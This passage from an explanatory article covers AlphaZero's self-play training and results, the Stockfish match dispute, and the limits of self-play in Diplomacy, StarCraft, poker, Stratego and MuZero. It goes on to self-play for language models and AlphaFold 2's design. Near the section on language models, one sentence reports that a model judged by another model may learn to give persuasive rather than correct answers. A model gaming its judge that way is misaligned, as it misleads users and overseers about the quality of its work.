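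AlphaZero's values are estimates from its network, so they are not exact. If B is actually a losing move with a true value of −0.5, the old policy's average value is −0.21 and the new policy's is −0.42, so the search has made the policy worse. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) limits the claim that search improves the policy to cases where the value estimates are "sufficiently accurate". It also points out that there is less data for training the value estimates than for training the policy. An eighty-move game provides eighty searches for the policy to imitate but only one result for training the value estimates.

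The loop can correct such mistakes. If the network overrates B, the program will play B, lose more often than it predicted, and lower its estimate. But this works only for positions that come up in its own games. And since the program plays only itself, getting better at beating itself doesn't guarantee that it will do better against every opponent.

A search can also fail to improve the policy because it has too few simulations. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what AlphaZero's visit counts approximate. It is the set of probabilities *y* that maximises

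Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P, y),

where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first part rewards high values and the second penalises departures from the network's policy. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on the values it has found and less on the policy it started with.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the ideal probabilities as those that make the scores of all moves equal. The search approaches these probabilities because it always tries the move with the highest score, and each extra visit reduces that move's bonus.

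With few simulations, the approximation is rough. For the ten simulations above, the ideal probabilities would be about 0.24, 0.71 and 0.05, if we count C's unknown value as 0. The visit shares give C zero, so the network learns to ignore a move the search never examined. Grill and colleagues show that if the ideal probabilities stay fixed, the error for any move is at most (m − 1)/(m + N), where *m* is the number of legal moves and *N* is the number of simulations. With 30 legal moves, the maximum error is 3.5 percentage points after 800 simulations and 72.5 after ten. When they replaced the visit counts with the exact solution, the program did better than AlphaZero at Atari video games and at controlling simulated bodies, especially with short searches.

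A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, changes how the search picks moves at the current position and how it builds the training target. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), it was designed to guarantee improvement even with few simulations, which AlphaZero does not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a proof of such improvement unusual for this family of searches, which people often use simply because they work. Inaccurate value estimates remain a problem for the newer methods. Oren and colleagues recently improved Gumbel AlphaZero's results in chess and small-board Go by making it rely less on uncertain value estimates.

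No theorem guarantees that AlphaZero improves with each round, let alone that it reaches perfect play. The evidence that self-play training works is experimental.

### AlphaGo Zero's results

To keep AlphaGo Zero from getting worse, each new version of its network played 400 games against the best version so far. The new version was used to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them. A new version that was only equally strong would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. AlphaZero later dropped the test and always used the latest network, apparently without harm.

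In its first training run, which lasted about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly, without the swings and sudden forgetting that earlier research had suggested. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games of a match played under the same conditions as the one in Seoul, with two hours of thinking time each. AlphaGo Zero ran on four tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

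To find out what self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design on human games from an online Go server. It learned to predict the human player's move 60% of the time, a record at that point. The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-play network overtook it within 24 hours. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54% of the moves and the self-play network 49%, but the self-play network was better at predicting who would win. It had apparently learned to play well in a different way from professionals.

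The two networks' training in this experiment differed in more than the source of the games. The human games were a fixed collection, whereas the self-play games got better as the network did. The human-trained network also learned only which move a player had chosen, while the self-play network learned how much of the search had gone to each move. The result therefore supports the self-play loop as a whole, but does not show that human games are useless as a starting point.

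The self-play games also show the order in which the program learned. After three hours, it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played new variants of its own more often. It was slow to learn ladders, long chases across the board that are among the first things people learn about Go.

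The second run lasted 40 days and 29 million games and used a network twice as deep. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move. To make the ratings comparable with those of human players, they included results from the matches against Lee Sedol and Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to an early AlphaGo in 2015.

| Program | Elo rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
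| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 3,144 | 176 graphics chips |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | not stated |

AlphaGo Master used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but it was first trained on human games and had some handcrafted Go knowledge. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11 in a match with two hours per side.

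The last row shows how much the search matters even after training. Without it, the program plays the move its policy rates highest, and its rating drops by 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, though nobody can measure so large a gap directly. The network alone is still close in strength to the version that beat Fan Hui, which did use search, because training had encoded in its weights much of what the searches found.

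### AlphaZero's results

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full AlphaZero results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, December 2018). They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Each of the three networks had its weights adjusted 700,000 times. Engineers had tuned AlphaGo Zero's settings for Go, but AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except for the noise and the size of the weight adjustments.

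| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to overtake an earlier champion program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
| Opponent in the main match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

According to the preprint, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess and 24 million of shogi. The preprint's figure for Go, 21 million, comes from an earlier 34-hour run. Silver and colleagues repeated the training, and AlphaZero reached similar strength each time, so the results did not depend on a lucky start.

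AlphaZero's opponent in Go was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the much stronger version trained for 40 days. The match showed that the method could work without using the symmetries of the Go board, but it did not establish AlphaZero as the strongest Go program DeepMind had built.

AlphaZero beat its opponents while examining far fewer positions. It examined about 60,000 a second in both chess and shogi, compared with 60 million for Stockfish in chess and 25 million for Elmo in shogi. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's. Its network takes much longer to evaluate a position than Stockfish's handcrafted formula did, but it directs the search to far fewer moves.

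### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The chess result was controversial from the start because of how DeepMind set up the first match. In the 100 games reported in the December 2017 preprint, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It played white in 25 of its wins. News reports focused on the lack of losses, but the preprint also included 1,200 games that started from popular human openings, and AlphaZero lost 24 of those.

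Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess* that the result was "not particularly meaningful". Both programs had a fixed one minute per move, although Stockfish's programmers had put much work into making it spend extra time at critical moments. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran on 64 parallel threads, more than anyone had properly tested, with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. Training used 5,000 chips, so the same work would have taken one chip more than two years, and Romstad called the "four hours" of training highly misleading given the hardware.

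AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs in its match against Stockfish. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that it had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop, but this was true only of the training.

For the 2018 paper, DeepMind repeated the match under the conditions of the 2016 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which Stockfish had won. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish now had 44 threads on 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and tables of perfect endgame play. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

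AlphaZero won again, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's average score fell from 64% to about 57%, and its lead fell from roughly 100 Elo points to 52. The longer thinking time may partly explain these changes, since strong programs draw more often when they have time to avoid mistakes. AlphaZero was still the stronger program, but the first match probably exaggerated its advantage.

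DeepMind also played extra matches to answer objections about the openings and the version of Stockfish used. *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019), a blog post that quotes the paper's supplement, reports 400 games from each popular human opening and 100 from each of 50 openings used in the 2016 championship. AlphaZero also beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening book. Lai said DeepMind picked this book because Stockfish itself had generated it, so critics could not accuse the company of choosing a bad one.

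The hardware remained unequal, and there was no obvious way to equalize it, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero was designed for them. ChessBase noted that one of these TPUs was about as fast as a $1,200 graphics card, so AlphaZero's match machine was powerful but obtainable. Outsiders still could not repeat the match, because DeepMind released neither the program nor its trained networks. Lai said the code was too closely tied to Google's internal systems, and that the published algorithms were what mattered. By the time the paper came out, the newest Stockfish version it covered was almost eleven months old.

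None of these objections affects whether AlphaZero is superhuman at chess. Its published matches were all against other programs, so the claim that it is superhuman depends on Stockfish being stronger than any person, which no one in the dispute doubted. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, one of the world's best players, told Doggers that he "wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish".

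## When self-play works and when it does not

Chess, shogi and Go suit self-play unusually well. Each has two players with opposed interests who can both see the whole board. A computer can play the games very quickly, and the rules determine who won. Researchers have tried self-play in games and other tasks that lack one or more of these features, with mixed results.

### Opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with a finite number of strategies has a value *v*:

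max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v

Here *x* and *y* are the two players' strategies, which may include random choices, and *u* is the first player's average result. The left side is the best result the first player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows *x* and picks the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest result the second player can hold the first player to. By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal. A player with a minimax strategy gets at least *v* on average against anyone, and in a balanced game *v* is an even score.

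This is why a program can prepare for human opponents by playing only against itself. It doesn't need to know how people play, because no opponent can beat a minimax strategy on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

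The argument fails when the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose two drivers who meet on a road each score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. In one population, 60% of drivers start on the left. Keeping left earns an average of 0.6 per meeting and keeping right earns 0.4, so drivers who copy whatever works better all end up on the left. In another population, only 40% start on the left, and everyone ends up on the right. Drivers in each population now score 1 whenever they meet one of their own, so more practice among themselves would change nothing. But a driver who moves to the other population scores 0 at every meeting.

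Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, which means that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the two drivers' strategies have to match. A two-player zero-sum game can also have several equilibria, but a player can take a strategy from any of them and still be sure of the game's value.

The board game Diplomacy has the same problem. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. The players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it exactly matches the attacker's order. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they must cooperate through their moves alone.

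Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA from random weights, without human games. They first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which keeps the full map but gives the players opposed interests. DORA averaged a score of 87% over 26 games against top human players. It was still far from a minimax strategy, since a second program trained only to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games.

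In the seven-player game, a program that does as well as the others scores one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the opponents, is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | copies of SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | copies of DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | copies of DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
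| DORA from the second run | copies of DORA from the first | 3.2% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | copies of SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA performs very well when the other players are copies of itself, but below average among programs that play like people. The two training runs used the same method with different random numbers, yet each produced a program that fails among copies of the other. The programs had apparently learned different conventions, like the two populations of drivers.

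The later program, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. Each simulated player maximises

average reward − λ × KL(π, τ),

where π is its policy, τ is a network that imitates human players, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A large λ keeps the player close to human play and a small one lets it pursue reward. The training games mix players with different values of λ, while Diplodocus itself competes with a small one. It therefore learns to do well among players who behave roughly like people.

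In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 players with at least five games, and averaged scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The margins of error were about four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues did not conclude that Diplodocus beats the best human players. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA supports their claim that self-play needs human data in this game.

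Self-play can also work in games with more than two players. It has worked in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

### Strategies that go in circles

Self-play often trains each version of a program to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, this can make the program go in circles. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 learns paper, version 3 learns scissors and version 4 learns rock again. Every version beats the one before it, yet version 4 is identical to version 1. The program never learns the minimax strategy, which is to choose at random, playing each option a third of the time.

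One remedy is fictitious play, in which each version trains against all earlier versions. After one rock, the best reply is paper. After one rock and one paper, the best reply is paper again, because it beats rock and ties with paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the program picks scissors, its next two versions pick scissors too. The versions still cycle through the three moves, but more and more slowly, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the history each approach a third. A player who picks at random from that history gets close to the minimax strategy, even though no single version does.

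A game is transitive if strategy A beats strategy C whenever A beats B and B beats C. A single Elo scale works well only if a game is roughly transitive. Rock, paper and scissors would all have the same rating, so the Elo formula would predict an even score for rock against paper, although paper always wins.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy combine both patterns. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Height represents strength, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the upper end because few strategies play extremely well, and at the lower end because few lose to almost everything. In between, many styles of play counter one another.

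Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the cycles can be enormous. Suppose each player can send the other *n* bits through its moves while both can still win. Then one can write 2ⁿ strategies that each signal their own number, read the opponent's number, and look up in a shared table who should win. The table can hold any pattern of results, including one cycle through all the strategies. In Go, each player can place stones on 180 points in its own half of the board in any order. The choice of order carries about 1,000 bits, and the player listed as the loser can then resign, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this, so the proof does not show how often training runs into cycles.

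Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning-top shape by creating about 1,000 players for each of several small games. They varied how far the players searched ahead and set some to play to lose. The games that people play had the expected shape, but some that theorists had invented did not. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were strongest among players with middling ratings.

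Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training with a group of players. At each step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the group on average. Small groups kept cycling through strategies without reaching the best one, but groups above a certain size nearly always reached it. A program with a good search and network design may start high up the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles to cover. This could explain why AlphaZero succeeded by training only against its latest network. The explanation is hard to test because nobody can map the strategies of full-size Go.

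Cycles were a serious problem in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army in real time. For DeepMind's program AlphaStar, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced plain self-play with a league of three kinds of player:

- Main agents, which play against themselves and against past members of the league. These are the programs the team wanted to make strong.
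- Main exploiters, which train against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters, which look for strategies that beat the whole league.

The main agents face difficult opponents more often than easy ones. In about half of their games, the chance of facing a given past player is proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w is the agent's win rate against that player and p is a setting. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 1% of these games against the first player, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. Under ordinary fictitious play, it would play a third of them against each.

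In a smaller experiment, a program trained by plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for one trained on a mixture of self-play and past opponents. But the self-play program's lowest win rate against its earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the program trained on the mixture. It had forgotten how to beat some strategies, which barely affected its rating.

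After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, which is not quite superhuman. It also depended on human games. It began by learning to imitate them, and it was penalized throughout training for straying too far from how people play. A version trained without human data reached a rating of only 149. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps that make aircraft worthwhile.

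### Hidden information

In chess, a move is as good as the position it leads to. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player bets 100 more. The opponent has a middling hand, so calling wins 200 chips if the bet is a bluff and loses 100 if it isn't. If a share *b* of the player's bets are bluffs, calling gains on average

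200b − 100(1 − b) = 300b − 100.

If the player never bluffs, the opponent should always fold, and strong hands win nothing extra. If more than a third of the bets are bluffs, the opponent should always call. At exactly a third, calling and folding are equally good, so the opponent has nothing to exploit. The player therefore needs a mixed strategy, one that bluffs at random with the right frequency.

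AlphaZero's tree search looks for the best move in a position that both sides can see, so it cannot work out these frequencies. Self-play is also prone to cycles here. If one version bluffs too much, the next learns to call more, the one after that learns to bluff less, and so on.

Poker programs overcame these difficulties in 2017. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the program Libratus beat champion players with aggressive "overbets" that were not part of top-level play at the time. The methods behind such programs need more computation as hidden information grows. They are practical in Texas hold'em because a player can hold only 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 different hands.

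Stratego is much harder because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that industrial research projects had spent years and millions of dollars on the game without overtaking the best humans. Their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train and used no human games.

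Ataraxos learns by self-play with regularisation, a penalty that limits how its policy changes. Early in training, the updates are large and the penalty is strong, and both shrink as training goes on. Sokota and colleagues found that keeping the two in proportion damps the cycles. A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, where the true answers are available. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of these pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each one, and adjusts its policy for that decision.

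Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. The match lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, so he had time to look for weaknesses. The match is therefore stronger evidence than an average over one-off games, although 20 games against one expert cannot rule out a rare strategy that beats the program. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

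Self-play does not always need special methods to handle hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used fairly plain self-play on an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play. Unlike AlphaStar, it needed neither a league nor human games, but Generals.io is a much simpler game than StarCraft.

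### A fast and accurate simulator

Self-play requires so many games that it is impractical with a slow simulator. The Generals.io team could run more than 40 million frames of the game per second on one chip. The simulator must also be accurate, or the program will learn to win a different game from the intended one.

AlphaZero also uses a simulator of the game's rules inside its search. DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaces the rules in the search with three learned functions:

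- s₀ = h(observations) turns what the program sees, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ) takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ) gives the policy and value for a hidden state, like AlphaZero's network.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and g three times, and uses f to evaluate the result. In training, it takes a position from a game it has played and feeds the next five moves of that game into g. It then adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the rewards it received, the search's choices and the eventual results. The hidden state only has to contain what the program needs for these predictions, so it doesn't have to describe the board.

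MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero's search was not designed for. Longer searches helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

DeepMind describes MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules because its search does without them. The program still has to play real games, though, so somebody has to supply a working version of chess or Go. That version also provides the list of legal moves in the current position and determines who won at the end.

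MuZero needs a great deal of this experience. For its best Atari results, it used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at the normal speed of 60 frames per second. A version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. A simulator can supply these frames in hours, but a single robot would have to collect the same amount of experience in real time. Laboratory measurements of proteins are far too slow for this kind of training.

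A learned model is also least reliable where the program has least experience. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested models from different stages of training on policies from other stages, and found that each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. MuZero's search is therefore less reliable for play very different from its own.

### An automatic judge

A mathematical proof in ordinary language needs an expert to check it, which is slow and expensive. If the proof is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that uses Lean to turn proof into a game. A position is what remains to be proved, a move is a step in the proof, and the program wins when nothing remains. AlphaProof learns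 which steps to try much as AlphaZero learns which moves to try.

Theorem proving has no opponent, so AlphaProof's training is not self-play in the strict sense. In chess, the program's opponent gets stronger as the program improves, but a theorem does not get harder, so AlphaProof needed a huge supply of problems. DeepMind automatically translated existing problems into about 80 million Lean statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). A bad translation can still be useful practice because Lean can check a proof of the statement as written. But Lean cannot check whether the statement matches what the original author meant.

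Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem is worth seven points, so they scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest in the competition. General models have since passed this level.

### Self-play for language models

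Computer code is also easy to check automatically, by running it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Absolute Zero* to train a language model on problems it wrote itself. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then tries three kinds of problem: predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that makes the program produce a given output, and writing a program that fits several examples.

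The model earns one reward for correct answers and another for proposing useful problems. If it solves a problem in a share *r* of its attempts, the reward for proposing that problem is 1 − *r*, or 0 if it never solves the problem. A problem it solves one time in four earns 0.75, and one it always solves earns 0. This pushes the model towards problems that are hard but possible, like those a well-matched opponent poses in chess.

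In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three simple games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a negotiation game. The rules determine the winner, as in AlphaZero's games. But they wanted to know whether the training would improve the models' reasoning elsewhere, and tested them mainly on mathematics and science questions.

| Method | Starting model | Average before | Average after | Comparison |
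|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 48.6 for the best similar model trained on human-selected problems |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 for the same model trained on human-selected problems |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 for the same model trained to imitate 25,000 expert games |

The two methods' average scores come from different tests, so they cannot be compared. In SPIRAL, imitating expert games produced more than half as much improvement as self-play, so some of the benefit may come from practice with games of any kind. Training against fixed opponents worked less well because the model learned to exploit their particular patterns of play.

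"Zero data" applies only to the extra training. All these models had already learned from vast amounts of human text, whereas AlphaZero started with random weights. The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. With Absolute Zero, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On problems like those in its training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving. SPIRAL added ten points to Qwen3-8B-Base but only two to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

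Training can also collapse. In SPIRAL's games, one side may have an advantage, such as moving first at noughts and crosses. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract each role's average result from its reward. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for that player and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps and did worse on other tasks.

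Much of the work from 2026 addresses these failures. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes collapse largely to a "diversity illusion", in which a model's new problems look varied but keep exercising the same few skills. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) and *Questioning the Questions* (2026) also aim to sustain this kind of training. A chess program does not run out of variety as easily, because the rules stay fixed and its opponent keeps improving.

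Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no proof checker or final score. Researchers can ask another language model to judge the answers, but the model in training may then learn to give persuasive answers instead of correct ones. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites a study of this problem, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

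## How AlphaFold learns from laboratory data

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. Measured structures for training are scarce, so Jumper and colleagues designed the network around facts about evolution and geometry. Researchers call such built-in assumptions a system's inductive bias.

### What related proteins reveal

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor usually keep much the same shape, even after many of their amino acids have changed. When a user enters a sequence, programs look for its relatives in large databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion sequences. They line up the relatives in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with a row for each protein and a column for each position along the chain. This invented alignment shows eight related proteins of six amino acids each, in the standard one-letter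 codes.

| Protein | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | M | K | L | G | E | A |
| Relative 1 | M | K | V | G | E | A |
| Relative 2 | M | E | L | G | K | A |
| Relative 3 | M | E | V | G | K | S |
| Relative 4 | M | K | L | G | E | S |
| Relative 5 | M | E | L | G | K | S |
| Relative 6 | M | K | V | G | E | S |
| Relative 7 | M | E | V | G | K | A |

Positions 2 and 5 always pair a K with an E, in either order. K (lysine) carries a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one, so they attract each other. If the two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation from K to E at position 2 puts two negative charges side by side and may weaken the structure. A later mutation from E to K at position 5 restores the attraction. Positions in contact therefore tend to change together, which biologists call co-evolution.

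Mutual information is one way to measure this:

I(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of rows with amino acid *a* at position *i* and *b* at position *j*, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each column alone. For positions 2 and 5, half the rows have K–E and half have E–K, so each letter determines the other and I = 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. For positions 2 and 3, all four combinations are equally common, so I = 4 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0. Positions 1 and 4 never change, so they give no evidence for or against contacts.

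Two positions can also vary together without touching. The course page *AlphaFold2 and OpenFold* describes the most common kind of false link, where A and C appear linked because both touch B. If A matches B in 90% of proteins and B matches C in 90%, A will match C in about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, even if A and C are far apart. Shared ancestry also causes false links, because a whole branch of the protein family may inherit two unrelated mutations from one ancestor.

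Earlier programs used fixed statistical formulas to separate direct links from indirect ones, but AlphaFold 2 does not. Jumper and colleagues hid or changed random letters in the alignment and trained the network to restore them. To do this well, the network must learn how positions depend on one another and how the proteins are related.

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences in the alignment cover a typical position, while having more than about 100 adds little. They suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the protein's rough shape but not to refine it.

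### Exchanging information between sequences and pairs

The largest part of the network is a stack of 48 blocks called the Evoformer. It works on two tables whose cells each hold a list of numbers. The alignment table has a row for each protein and a column for each position. The pair table has a row and a column for each position in the target, so cell (i, j) describes how positions *i* and *j* relate. If laboratories have already measured the structures of close relatives, the program also feeds up to four of these structures, called "templates", into the pair table, according to *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a guide to the program's code.

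Each block passes information from the alignment table to the pair table by multiplying pairs of columns together, row by row, and averaging the products. In the invented alignment, let K and L count as +1 and E and V as −1. For positions 2 and 5, the product is −1 in all eight rows, so the average is −1. For positions 2 and 3, four products are +1 and four are −1, so the average is 0. The pair table receives a strong signal for the positions that co-evolve and none for the others. The real network does the same with lists of numbers instead of single values, and it learns in training which numbers should represent each amino acid.

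Information also flows from the pair table back to the alignment table. Within each row of the alignment table, the network uses attention, a calculation in which each cell collects information from other cells and weights some more heavily than others. The pair table adjusts those weights so that positions that seem to be in contact exchange more information. Because every block passes information in both directions, a better guess about contacts improves the reading of the alignment, and vice versa.

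### Keeping distances consistent

A table of pairs can contain distances that no three-dimensional structure could have. Suppose positions 2 and 5 are 6 ångströms apart and positions 5 and 9 are 7 ångströms apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Then positions 2 and 9 must be between 1 and 13 Å apart, because no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. A table that puts them 20 Å apart therefore describes an impossible structure.

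The Evoformer deals with this through triangle updates. To update the cell for positions *i* and *j*, it goes through every third position *k* and combines the cells for the other two sides of the triangle. In simplified form, one of these updates is

change in z(i, j) = Σ over k of a(i, k) × b(j, k),

where *z* is the pair table and *a* and *b* are numbers that the network computes from it. A chain of 384 amino acids has 384² or about 147,000 cells in its pair table and needs about 57 million such products for one update. A second kind of triangle update uses attention instead. Jumper and colleagues found that either kind alone gives accurate structures and that both together do better.

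These updates make it easy for the network to learn the triangle rule, but they don't force the distances to obey it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who reviewed DeepMind's paper before publication, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that many groups, including AlQuraishi's own, had tried to impose geometry as a mathematical constraint, whereas DeepMind built it into the paths information takes through the network.

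### From pairs to coordinates

The structure module turns the Evoformer's output into a shape. It represents each amino acid's backbone as a small rigid triangle of three atoms, with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. The module then moves and turns each one eight times, using the same weights each time.

The module calculates the moves using a spatial form of attention. It places several points around each amino acid, and two amino acids influence each other more when their points are close together. Only the distances between points matter, so rotating the whole protein doesn't change the result. Otherwise, the network would have to learn separately that a protein seen upside down is the same protein.

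The design lets the triangles drift apart as they move, even though real amino acids form an unbroken chain. If the chain had to stay connected, correcting one part would move everything after it out of place. Training discourages breaks in the finished structure, and a short physical simulation then repairs any that remain. The simulation makes the structure more chemically realistic but does not improve measured accuracy.

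### How training measures error

The main error that training reduces is what Jumper and colleagues call the frame-aligned point error:

FAPE = average over k and i of min(c, |xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾|)

The calculation aligns the predicted structure with the measured one so that the triangle of amino acid *k* matches exactly. In this alignment, xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the predicted position of atom *i*, yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its measured position, and *c* is a cap that stops a few huge errors from dominating. The calculation repeats this for every amino acid and averages the results.

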